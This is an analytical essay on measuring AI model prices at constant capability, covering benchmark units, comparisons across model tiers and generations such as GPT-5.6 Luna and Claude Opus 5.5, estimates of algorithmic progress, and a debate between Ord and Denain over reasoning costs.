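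Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues, whose work Stanford HAI describes, found that some apparent leaps in ability came from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. On 20-step problems with no partial credit, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12%. At 95% a step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. The share of problems solved therefore rises sharply while accuracy on each step improves steadily.

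### Whether cheap models catch up

Suppose a cheap model's accuracy improves from 50% to 80% in a year while the best model's goes from 90% to 97%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 17, but it stays about the same in logits, at 2.2 and 2.1. The gap widens when measured as a ratio of errors, since the cheap model goes from making five times as many mistakes as the best one to nearly seven times as many.

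Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models with a limited computing budget would approach the performance of the best models, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that this conclusion depends on the metric. They compare a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays constant. Effective computing grows for both because chips and algorithms improve, but it grows by a factor of *b* per year for the first developer and by a smaller factor, *a*, for the second.

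If the score has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap between them eventually closes. If a well-behaved score has no limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of effective computing, which is extremely slow. After t years, the logarithm of effective computing is roughly t·ln(b) for one developer and t·ln(a) for the other, so the difference between these logarithms keeps growing. Their ratio is constant, so taking the logarithm again gives a constant difference.

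Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons. They start both developers at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, an earlier METR estimate. With their growth rates, the developer on a constant budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

| Years after the start | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, constant budget | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, constant budget |
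|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 19% | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 80 minutes |
| 7 | 99% | 87% | 400 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

In this calculation, which is an illustration and not a forecast, the gap in success on one-hour tasks widens to about 34 points after three and a half years, which looks like divergence, and then closes. Under the same trend, the ratio of time horizons keeps growing, from less than 2 to more than 200. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour would eventually notice little difference between the two developers' models, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible task would always notice a difference.

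Some rewards, such as a contract for the best-scoring model, go to whoever is ahead, so a closing gap in scores may not help the developer that spends less. The analysis also holds the cost of training constant, rather than the price customers pay. Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to spending on answers, where scores with an upper limit again converge, but they leave open what happens when one developer spends more on both training and answers.

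### Tests to run before publishing a rate

Analysts can test a price trend for most of these faults with data they already have. They can first refit the scale without the suspect benchmarks and check whether the price gradient, the capability gain and the ranking change. They can then leave out other sets of the same size for comparison. With ten linking benchmarks, there are 210 ways to remove six. If removing the suspect six changes the rate far more than removing most other sets does, the problem lies with those six and not with having fewer benchmarks. This test would not identify a fault that all ten share.

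An analyst should report a constant-price result in percentage points, logits and errors, with the guessing correction where it applies. If the conclusion depends on the unit, the analyst has to say which buyer's needs the headline unit reflects. The analyst should also report the rate from the threshold method, which doesn't require choosing a unit.

A single capability number may also hide how good a model is at the skill a buyer needs. Zhu compared the scale with statistical models fitted to individual questions on five benchmarks. The rankings agreed fairly well on most of them, but the correlation on chess puzzles was only 0.10, across just 20 AI models. A trend on the general scale would be little use to a buyer who wanted to know the price of that skill.

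Private tasks can show whether two models that match on a public test are really equivalent. To check the 725-fold fall from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, a tester could give both models a few hundred unpublished science questions. If Luna scored clearly lower, part of the fall would reflect a loss of capability. With 200 questions, the difference between two scores near 81% would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the test would not reliably detect a gap much smaller than 8 points.

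Zhu recommends publishing an index with its range across the treatments of error, and changing the linking benchmarks widens that range. Across the six combinations of error treatment and linking benchmarks in Zhu's audit, the price of constant-quality tokens fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year. Each rate also has sampling error, and for two of the three rates calculated without the suspect benchmarks, the 95% interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

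## Comparing models across generations and price tiers

Announcements and news reports seldom fit a trend through many models. They usually compare one new model with one old one, and the choice of pair decides which question the result answers. Suppose a company sells two models in each of two years, with these average costs per task and scores on one test:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
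| Flagship | $10, 60% | $15, 80% |
| Budget model | $1, 40% | $1, 62% |

### Which pair answers which question

Four pairs link the two years, and the company could truthfully advertise any of them:

| Pair | Result | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Old flagship, new flagship | 20 points more for 50% more money | Only the place at the top of the range |
| Old flagship, new budget model | 2 points more for a tenth of the money | Score, nearly |
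| Old budget model, new budget model | 22 points more for the same money | Price |
| Old budget model, new flagship | 40 points more for 15 times the money | Nothing |

Comparing the two flagships shows how the frontier has moved. Comparing the old flagship with the new budget model shows that the price of a 60% score has fallen at least tenfold. Comparing the old budget model with the new flagship mixes a year of progress with a jump from the cheapest model to the most expensive one, and no buyer needs that comparison.

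An analyst has to interpolate when the question falls between the models on sale. Nobody sells a $10 model in year two, so a buyer with $10 a task could get three different answers:

- If no single task may cost more than $10, the buyer gets the budget model's 62%.
- If $10 is an average, the buyer can send 64% of the tasks to the flagship and the rest to the budget model, which scores about 74%.
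- A straight line between the two models, with the score in logits and the cost on a logarithmic scale, gives 78%.

The line relies on a model or effort setting that may not exist, but a buyer can get 74% with the models on sale. By that more cautious figure, 14 of the flagship's 20 extra points were available at the old price, and the other 6 came from the extra $5.

The same methods give a year-one price for a 50% score. Mixing the two models gives $5.50, and the line gives about $3.20. Neither method gives a year-one price for an 80% score, because no model on sale that year reached it.

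OpenAI's November 2026 releases allow a similar two-by-two comparison. The older pair is GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8, and GPT-6.2 Sol still costs $2. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Sol half a point behind GPT-6 Astra on a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. This compares the old flagship with a cheaper model released two months later. Between the two flagships, the price fell only 20%. The fivefold cost difference is OpenAI's own figure and covers one test.

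### What counts as a tier

"Flagship" and "budget" have no agreed meaning. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models mainly by price per million input tokens: more than $5 for flagships, $0.50 to $5 for middle-tier models, and less than $0.50 for economy models. This rule puts GPT-5.5 in the middle tier because it cost exactly $5 at launch, though OpenAI launched it as its best model. The rule would also move Anthropic's Opus line from flagship to middle tier, since Opus 4 cost $15 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 cost $5 six months later. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* still calls Opus 4.5 Anthropic's flagship.

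A price band also hides price falls. A flagship whose price drops to $5 leaves the band, so the remaining flagships always cost more than that. A separate problem is that Du does not apply the bands strictly. GPT-4, at $30, appears among the flagships and also at the start of a middle-tier sequence that ends with GPT-4.1 at $2. The line Du fits to the middle tier starts at $60.73, compared with $15.79 for the flagship line, and would take five and a half years to fall to $5.

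Du reports that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier, every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years in the flagship tier. The fitted trend for flagships explains only 3% of the variation. These figures depend heavily on which models Du assigned to each tier.

Sellers define their own tiers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Sol, Terra and Luna as "durable capability tiers", with the number marking the generation. Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output in June, and $2 and $10 by late September, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). Woolf judged GPT-6 Sol a dud, but found that GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, performed about as well as the much more expensive Astra. Neither price nor capability stayed constant under the Sol name. Comparing models by tier name suits a customer who always buys Sol and wants to know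 how the bill and the results will change. For other questions, the analyst should define a tier by a measured score or by a price limit chosen in advance.

### GPT-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash

Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in token prices, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. GPT-3 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of Google's cheap models. Quality also improved. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, gives MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4, and Du notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

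The 600-fold price difference between GPT-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash is the product of a fourfold drop over time and a 150-fold difference between two models on sale in the same month. OpenAI's o1, a flagship on sale in early 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens, a quarter of GPT-3's price and 150 times Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

The 600-fold figure does give a lower limit on the price drop for a buyer still content with GPT-3's answers, who could get better ones in 2025 for a six-hundredth of the price. Spread over four years and eight months, though, that is only 3.9-fold a year. Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), makes a better comparison by holding the score at 64.8% on MMLU, the level of GPT-3.5. It finds that the price fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The total drop is smaller, about 286-fold, but the rate is much faster, about 19-fold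 a year, although it is still calculated from only two prices.

Du estimates that between early 2023 and late 2025, the cost of a given level of quality fell 99.3%, or about 140-fold, while performance at a given price rose 46.7%. Both figures depend on how Du scores each model's quality.

### GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Eleven weeks later it released a new budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 and $6. Kaliaperumal describes Luna as last quarter's flagship capability at a fifth of the token price, but Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on only 9 of the 23 benchmarks Kaliaperumal compared and worse on the other 14. Across all the rows that the two models share in OpenAI's launch tables, Luna did better on 15 and worse on 24.

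Kaliaperumal argues that the wins matter more because they include 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work. That may be right for a company that buys help with coding, but Luna's weaker recall would matter more to a law firm that searches very long case files. On a test of recall from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

A count of wins and losses is a poor test of equality in any case, since a loss by one point and a loss by forty count the same. A constant-capability comparison asks which GPT-5.6 model was the cheapest to match GPT-5.5 on each test:

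| Test | GPT-5.5 | Cheapest GPT-5.6 model to match it | Fall in token price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 59.4% | Luna, 62.7% | 5 times |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 54.8 | Terra, 55 | 2 times |
| Recall, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 81.5% | Terra, 89.6% | 2 times |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 72.5% | Sol, 83% | None |
| Recall, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 74% | None (Sol, 73.8%) | None |

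In eleven weeks, the price of matching GPT-5.5 fell fivefold, twofold or not at all, depending on the test. The result in the last row depends on a difference of 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

In July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, so the fivefold fall became 25-fold and the twofold falls became 2.5-fold. Kaliaperumal's paper, published in August, uses the July price.

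These price drops are per token. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, OpenAI estimated that Luna came close to GPT-5.5's best score at less than half the cost, even though Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5's. If the cost was close to half, Luna used about two and a half times as many tokens.

The model with the lowest token price that matches an older model's score may not be the cheapest per task. Kaliaperumal compared index scores and costs per task for 15 combinations of GPT-5.6 model and reasoning effort. For every Terra setting, some Luna or Sol setting scored at least as high at the same or lower cost per task. Luna's best score was 51.2, so the setting that matched Terra's 55 must have been one of Sol's. Sol at reduced effort was therefore probably the cheapest way to match GPT-5.5 on this index, although Sol costs twice as much per token as Terra.

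### Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5

Claude Opus 5.5 has list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical work costs 40% less. Anthropic also cut the price of reading cached input by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, and says the new model uses fewer tokens per task.

An invented workload shows how far the prices alone can go. Suppose a coding agent gets through a million tokens, of which 960,000 are cache reads, 30,000 are fresh input and 10,000 are output:

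| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $0.480 | $0.192 |
| Fresh input | $0.150 | $0.120 |
| Output | $0.250 | $0.200 |
| Total | $0.880 | $0.512 |

The bill falls 42% even if token use stays the same. A customer who uses no caching saves only 20% from the new prices, and would need to use 25% fewer tokens per task to reach the 40% saving Anthropic claims. That claim is plausible for agents but doubtful for short, one-off requests.

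Woolf expects savings of 40% to 60%, reasoning that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of coding agents' token spending. That range is probably closer to cache reads' share of tokens than to their share of the cost. In the example, cache reads are 96% of the tokens but only 55% of the Opus 5 bill, because an output token costs fifty times as much as a cached one.

Caching matters even more for Fable 5.1, which has the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but cache reads at $0.25 instead of $1. A price series based only on input and output prices would show no change, even though the example workload would cost 41% less. Such a series can also miss cost increases. Opus 4.7 had the same base prices as Opus 4.6 but cost 30% to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

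Opus 5 is also the wrong starting point for a constant-capability comparison, because Opus 5.5 is a better model. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 when Anthropic released it three weeks earlier, so the list price of that level of capability fell 60%. On the example workload, the bill drops 51%, from $1.04 to $0.51. Opus 5.5 is therefore 20%, 42%, 51% or 60% cheaper, depending on which old model it is compared with and whether the comparison uses list prices or a bill.

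### Traps, symptoms and remedies

| Trap | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A tier name moves up in price | The newest model in a cheap line costs several times as much as an older one | Compare at one price or one score, and use names only to find the models |
| A seller adds a tier above the old top | "The flagship" gets more expensive while each named line gets cheaper | Track the best model and the named line as separate series |
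| One model runs at several effort settings | The score and the cost come from different runs | Take both from the same run, and plot every setting |
| The seller retires the old model | New test runs fail, or another model answers them | Save outputs, token counts and prices while the model is on sale |
| A start or end date catches or misses a release | Moving a date by a few weeks changes the rate a lot | Report the rate for several pairs of dates |
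| An average covers a changing set of models | The average moves when sellers have changed no prices | Recalculate it for the models on sale at both dates |

The price of a company's budget model can rise sharply between generations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 for input in February 2025, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which fills the same role in November 2026, costs $1.50, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Comparing the two as budget models would show a fifteenfold price rise, but Hydrogen is far more capable, and models cheaper than Gemini 2.0 Flash may well exist elsewhere. Flagship prices can rise too. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 launched at double OpenAI's previous price.

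OpenAI added a tier above its previous top tier in September 2026, as Anthropic had in June by putting Fable 5 above Opus. In July, OpenAI called Sol its flagship, at an input price of $5. It released GPT-6 Astra at $10 on September 3 and GPT-6 Sol at $2 on September 22. Over eleven weeks, the flagship's input price doubled and Sol's fell 60%. Both series are valid, but the flagship series switches from Sol to Astra in September, so it shows a price increase that customers who stayed with Sol did not pay.

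A subtler mistake is to combine the score from one effort setting with the cost of another. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable 5 by 13.1 points at its best, and by 11.4 points at medium effort, at about a quarter of the cost. Reporting this as "13 points better at a quarter of the cost" would mix two different runs. The highest setting also does not always give the highest score. Anthropic's comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, uses the second-highest setting for Opus 5.5 and a lower one for GPT-6 Astra, because those settings gave each model its best result.

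Some comparisons will be hard to check once the older models are retired. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. After o3 shuts down, outsiders will generally be unable to rerun it to check the 725-fold fall from o3 to Luna. OpenAI's suggested replacements also cross tiers, with GPT-6 Luna replacing GPT-4o, once a flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol replacing o3. Google's practice is riskier for testers who overlook it. According to TecAdmin, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro will go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1, 2026, so a script that still requests the old model would record the newer model's answers under the old name.

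The choice of end date can change the measured price decline tenfold within one summer. Kaliaperumal measured a 60-fold fall from GPT-3's $60 to Luna's $1 launch price. Three weeks later Luna cost $0.20 and the same calculation gave 300-fold, and on September 22 GPT-6 Luna made it 600-fold. Promotional prices also complicate the comparison because some become permanent. Gemini 4 Carbon's input price was $2 until the end of November 2026 and was due to rise to $4 the next day, but Woolf records that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5's temporary launch price permanent. An analyst should mark promotional prices as provisional.

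*OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) counted 252 price changes among the marketplace's 374 paid models in one month, and half of those changes returned a model to a price it had had within the previous 30 days. Most models' prices did not change. For models whose prices do change, the median over a month is safer to use in comparisons than the price on one day.

Two studies of average prices seem to contradict each other, mostly because they cover different models. Du's median input price falls from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a machine-run analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, finds that prices barely vary with release date from 2023 to 2026. Only 16 of the 60 prices that Du tested for a break in the trend date from before May 2024, when few cheap models were on sale. The OpenRouter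 sample contains only models still listed in November 2026, at that month's prices, so it leaves out old models that sellers have withdrawn.

Averages weighted by use have the same weakness. Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models, in which the average cost of a token fell to 43.3% of its April 2026 level. Price cuts explain some of the drop, but the average would also fall at unchanged prices if customers moved to cheaper models or their agents reread more cached text.

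## Forecasting from a price trend

Past price falls are a guide to future ones only if their causes continue. A seller can charge less because chips have improved, it needs less computing per answer, or it has accepted a smaller profit. Engineers may keep improving chips and software for many years. But a profit margin can shrink only until the price is close to the cost, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in an earlier post on 2025 prices.

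Suppose an answer costs a seller $1 to produce and the seller charges $5. Over the next year the cost falls fourfold, to 25 cents, and rivals force the price down to the same level, a 20-fold drop. A forecaster who extends that rate expects a price of 1.25 cents a year later. But the seller has no margin left to cut, so if the cost falls fourfold again, the price will be 6.25 cents, five times the forecast.

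### Chips, margins and algorithms

*The Price of Progress* separates the three causes by treating open-weight prices as close to the cost of computing, so that their trend reflects technology alone. Gundlach and colleagues divide that trend by the yearly fall in hardware costs and attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad label that includes smaller models, better training data and better software for running them. Any extra speed in the closed-model trend counts as competition. Their published rates, for models on the Pareto frontier, give this split:

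| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The three parts multiply to give the top row. In logs, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and competition for 9%. On AIME, algorithms account for 48% and competition for 37%. The competition row compares open-weight models with all models, including the open ones, so it may understate the effect on closed models.

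The hardware figure comes from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves about 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, but 30% more performance for the same money cuts the cost by only 23%. Correcting this raises the algorithm part slightly, to about 3.5.

A larger doubt is whether general computing power is the right measure of a chip that runs language models, because memory and the links between chips also matter. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the same chips, spending cancels out, and the growth factor for agent capacity per dollar was about 1.8 times that for computing power per dollar. Had the same been true in 2024 and 2025, hardware would explain about a 2.5-fold yearly fall in cost,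 and algorithms only 1.8-fold. This is a rough bound, because GPQA Diamond does not test agents.

The split also depends on which models are included. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, including those off the Pareto frontier, the cost at a constant score fell only 1.2-fold a year. This is less than the hardware improvement, so the same method implies that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues think that developers of the models off the frontier were aiming for speed or for skills that GPQA Diamond does not test. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means that "about 3 times a year" applies only to models on the frontier, not to the whole market. Even for those models, the 90% intervals are 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

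They also cite an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for hardware. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a slower pace than theirs.

One piece of evidence supports the assumption about open-weight prices. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, the price of closed models dropped suddenly and the price of open ones did not, which is hard to explain by technology that both kinds of developer could use. But hosts may set prices for fast service instead of the lowest cost, as the earlier post acknowledges in its comments. Open models also trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, and closed models hold most of the top scores, so the open-weight trend is a poor guide to prices at newly reached scores, where they fall fastest. And a host that rents out another developer's model has no training costs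 to recover, so closed sellers may never be able to cut their margins as far.

List prices add further noise because they include launch discounts, early premiums and perhaps sales below cost, none of which a forecaster can see directly. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within one six-week period in 2026. The three companies are unlikely to have found the same technical saving at once, though they could all have received new chips at about the same time. If competition caused the cuts, they are a poor basis for a long-term forecast, and any price below cost may have to rise.

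### How fast algorithms improve

Most research on algorithmic progress concerns training, the one-time process that creates a model, not the cost of answers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) started from an equation that predicts a model's error at guessing the next piece of text from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D. They assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and text, so that after y years of progress, a model with N parameters and D text does as well as an older one with N·e^(g·y) parameters and D·e^(h·y) text, where g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the computation needed to reach a given error falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. They estimated this factor at about 3, using models released between 2012 and 2023.

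*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. MIRI applied the threshold method to training compute at each level of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Compute fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold in a weighted average, which MIRI rounds to 60.

The two estimates hold different things constant. Ho and colleagues fix the error at predicting text and count only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI fixes a score on a set of benchmarks, so its estimate also captures later training that teaches a model to reason. MIRI uses each model's score at the highest reasoning effort but ignores the computing used to answer, so a model that needs little training but reasons at length looks very efficient.

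MIRI also measures only catch-up, which is how quickly followers can repeat what a leader has done. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible, and they can train on answers generated by the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computing. That 3% excludes the computing used to train the larger model. A price forecast that relies on catch-up therefore assumes that somebody keeps paying to build the leading models and that followers can keep learning from them.

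Critics of MIRI's method pointed to its erratic results, which range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the index level. An older problem with thresholds explains some of this. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* describes it for image recognition. If a threshold is easy, early models can reach it with a little more computing, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. If it is hard, early models might need almost unlimited computing to reach it, so algorithms seem to explain everything. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computing for their ability. Without them, the average drops from 57 to 44 and the median stays at 16.

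Training and answering costs are linked, though loosely. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the computing for each token is proportional to a model's parameters, which grow with the square root of the training computing. On that rule, a model that needs a hundredth of the training computing costs a tenth as much per token. Applied to the published estimates, it gives:

| Estimate | What stays constant | Yearly fall in training computing | Implied yearly fall in cost per token |
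|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error at predicting text | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Place on Epoch AI's capability scale | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | Capability in general | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| MIRI | Score on the Intelligence Index | 16- to 60-fold | 4- to 8-fold |

This brings the training estimates much closer to the threefold figure for answers. It also shows that the match between the two threefold figures is a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 estimate for training with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for answers and notes how well they agree, but under the square-root rule, threefold progress in training would make tokens only 1.7 times cheaper.

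The rule can fail completely for the cost of a task. MIRI compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one used about a tenth as much computing to train and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens at a similar price.

Epoch AI's best guess has an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its account of the causes gives two reasons progress might slow. Much of the progress may come from better training data, on which developers now spend billions of dollars. Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, measured progress would slow if training budgets stopped growing.

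MIRI made a testable forecast along with its estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. MIRI expected some model to reach 65 within a year using about a twentieth as many operations. The critic who had questioned the method expected about a thirteenth, so they disagreed far less about future progress than they had about past progress. Checking the forecast will require the 2025 version of the index, because even GPT-5.5 scored only 54.8 on a 2026 version.

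### A task that first costs $100

A price forecast starts on the day a model first completes a task. Suppose the task costs $100 that day. If its price falls by 47% a quarter, Emberson and Roodman's average, it will cost 62 cents after eight quarters ($100 × 0.53⁸) and 0.4 cents after sixteen.

But that average mixes old and new scores, and the task is new. On their figures, its cost should fall 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. In logs these are 1.08 and 0.39. If the log rate declines evenly, it averages 0.73 over the eight quarters, which adds up to 5.86. The cost falls by a factor of e^5.86, or 350, to 29 cents. Eight more quarters at 32% multiply that by 0.68⁸, or 0.046, and leave 1.3 cents. (If the percentage declines evenly instead of the log rate, the results are 38 cents and 1.7 cents.)

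The table adds two slower cases. One assumes that margins can fall no further and uses the open-weight trend on GPQA Diamond. The other assumes that only chips improve.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Time to reach $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall of 47% a quarter | $7.89 | $0.62 | $0.05 | $0.004 | 11 months |
| Fall slows from 66% to 32% a quarter | $2.67 | $0.29 | $0.06 | $0.013 | 7 months |
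| Open-weight trend, 4.6-fold a year | $21.74 | $4.73 | $1.03 | $0.22 | 18 months |
| Better chips only, 30% a year | $70 | $49 | $34 | $24 | 6.5 years |

The price on the slowing path stays below the price on the steady path for almost three years. If a forecaster knows that price declines slow as a capability ages, and so lowers the average rate of decline for a brand-new capability, the forecast gets worse. The forecasts of when the price reaches $10 are also fairly close, at 7 to 18 months, as long as algorithms keep improving. After four years, the prices in the first three rows differ by a factor of nearly 60, and those in the top and bottom rows by a factor of 6,000.

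The later columns depend on much weaker evidence. The 32% rate describes scores about two years old, and the projection assumes that the fall will not slow further. Rates can also change abruptly. In December 2025, a forecaster who extended that year's fall in Zhu's token index would have expected another 40% drop by July 2026, but the index did not fall at all.

Other costs soon matter more than the choice of path. If checking each result takes $1 of a person's working time, the task costs $1.62 in total after two years on the steady path and $1.29 on the slowing one. After four years it costs about $1 on either path.

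### Ord and Denain on the cost of thinking

These paths are central to a disagreement about how quickly useful AI will spread. Ord expects real use of AI agents to lag further and further behind the tasks they can do in tests, because the newest abilities cost too much. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's reply, expects those costs to be a temporary burden.

Ord also bases his case on reinforcement learning, which is now largely how developers improve models. He argues that its main benefit is to let models make good use of longer reasoning, which customers pay for on every task, whereas developers pay for training once. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to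 66%. In logits, the gains are 2.8 and 1.4, so reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, or 10,000 times the computing to match 100 times the reasoning.

Denain agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do, and that harder tasks take more steps. But he doubts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times longer reasoning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and the charts showed only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much from extra computing as a standard one. If o1's successors improved that much, reinforcement learning would need only 100 times more computing to match that gain.

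His main reply is that the cost of any given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Smaller models learn from larger ones, software runs them more efficiently, and developers train them to use shorter reasoning, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. At that pace, a hundredfold increase in reasoning costs becomes affordable within two to three years. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

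Although the cost of each ability falls fast, each new record tends to cost more than the last. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, each passing year adds between six months and almost two years to the wait for a new record to fall to today's cost. A person's fee for taking the same test would not rise, so this lengthening wait is the growing gap that Ord predicts. The gap would be smaller if newly reached scores keep getting cheaper faster than older ones.

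Two benchmarks from late 2026 provide evidence for both sides. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply, and models can reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each. But 150 answers cost under $3 at a score of about 88% and about $8 at 95%, and the last 3.5 points cost another $20. The cost of a fully correct answer to any one question has risen because answers have lengthened faster than token prices have fallen.

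The gap is wider for agents. On the 77 tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, and a full run cost about $30,581, or $838 per solved task. A full run with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $285, or $19 per solved task. Those figures imply that Astra solved a little under half of the tasks and hy4 about a fifth, so each additional task Astra solved beyond hy4's total cost roughly $1,400.

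The same 77 tasks could test Denain's claim. If he is right, some model should match Astra's pass rate for about $3,000 to $6,000 by October 2027. The model would also have to match Astra on similar unpublished tasks, because he suspects small models trained on larger ones do better on benchmarks than in real use. A cost still above $10,000 would suggest his range does not apply to long tasks.

Testing Ord's prediction requires a series of record-setting models instead. He wanted to see hourly cost plotted against release date for a larger and more representative set of models, and he thought METR could produce this fairly easily. The data would support his view if each new record cost a larger share of a person's pay for the same work, and if the wait until that share became acceptable kept growing. A level share would count against it. Both men could be right about the trends they are watching,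 in which case companies would get cheap versions of older abilities while the newest ones stayed too expensive for most work.

### First appearances and total spending

A price series begins when a model first reaches a score, so its slope can't be used to predict when a model will first reach a harder one. The prices of two tasks could fall along the same path from $100 to 29 cents, even if models first managed one in 2025 and don't manage the other until 2035. MIRI separates catch-up from progress at the frontier for this reason. Frontier progress depends on how well a larger budget works with current methods, and nobody can observe that without spending the money.

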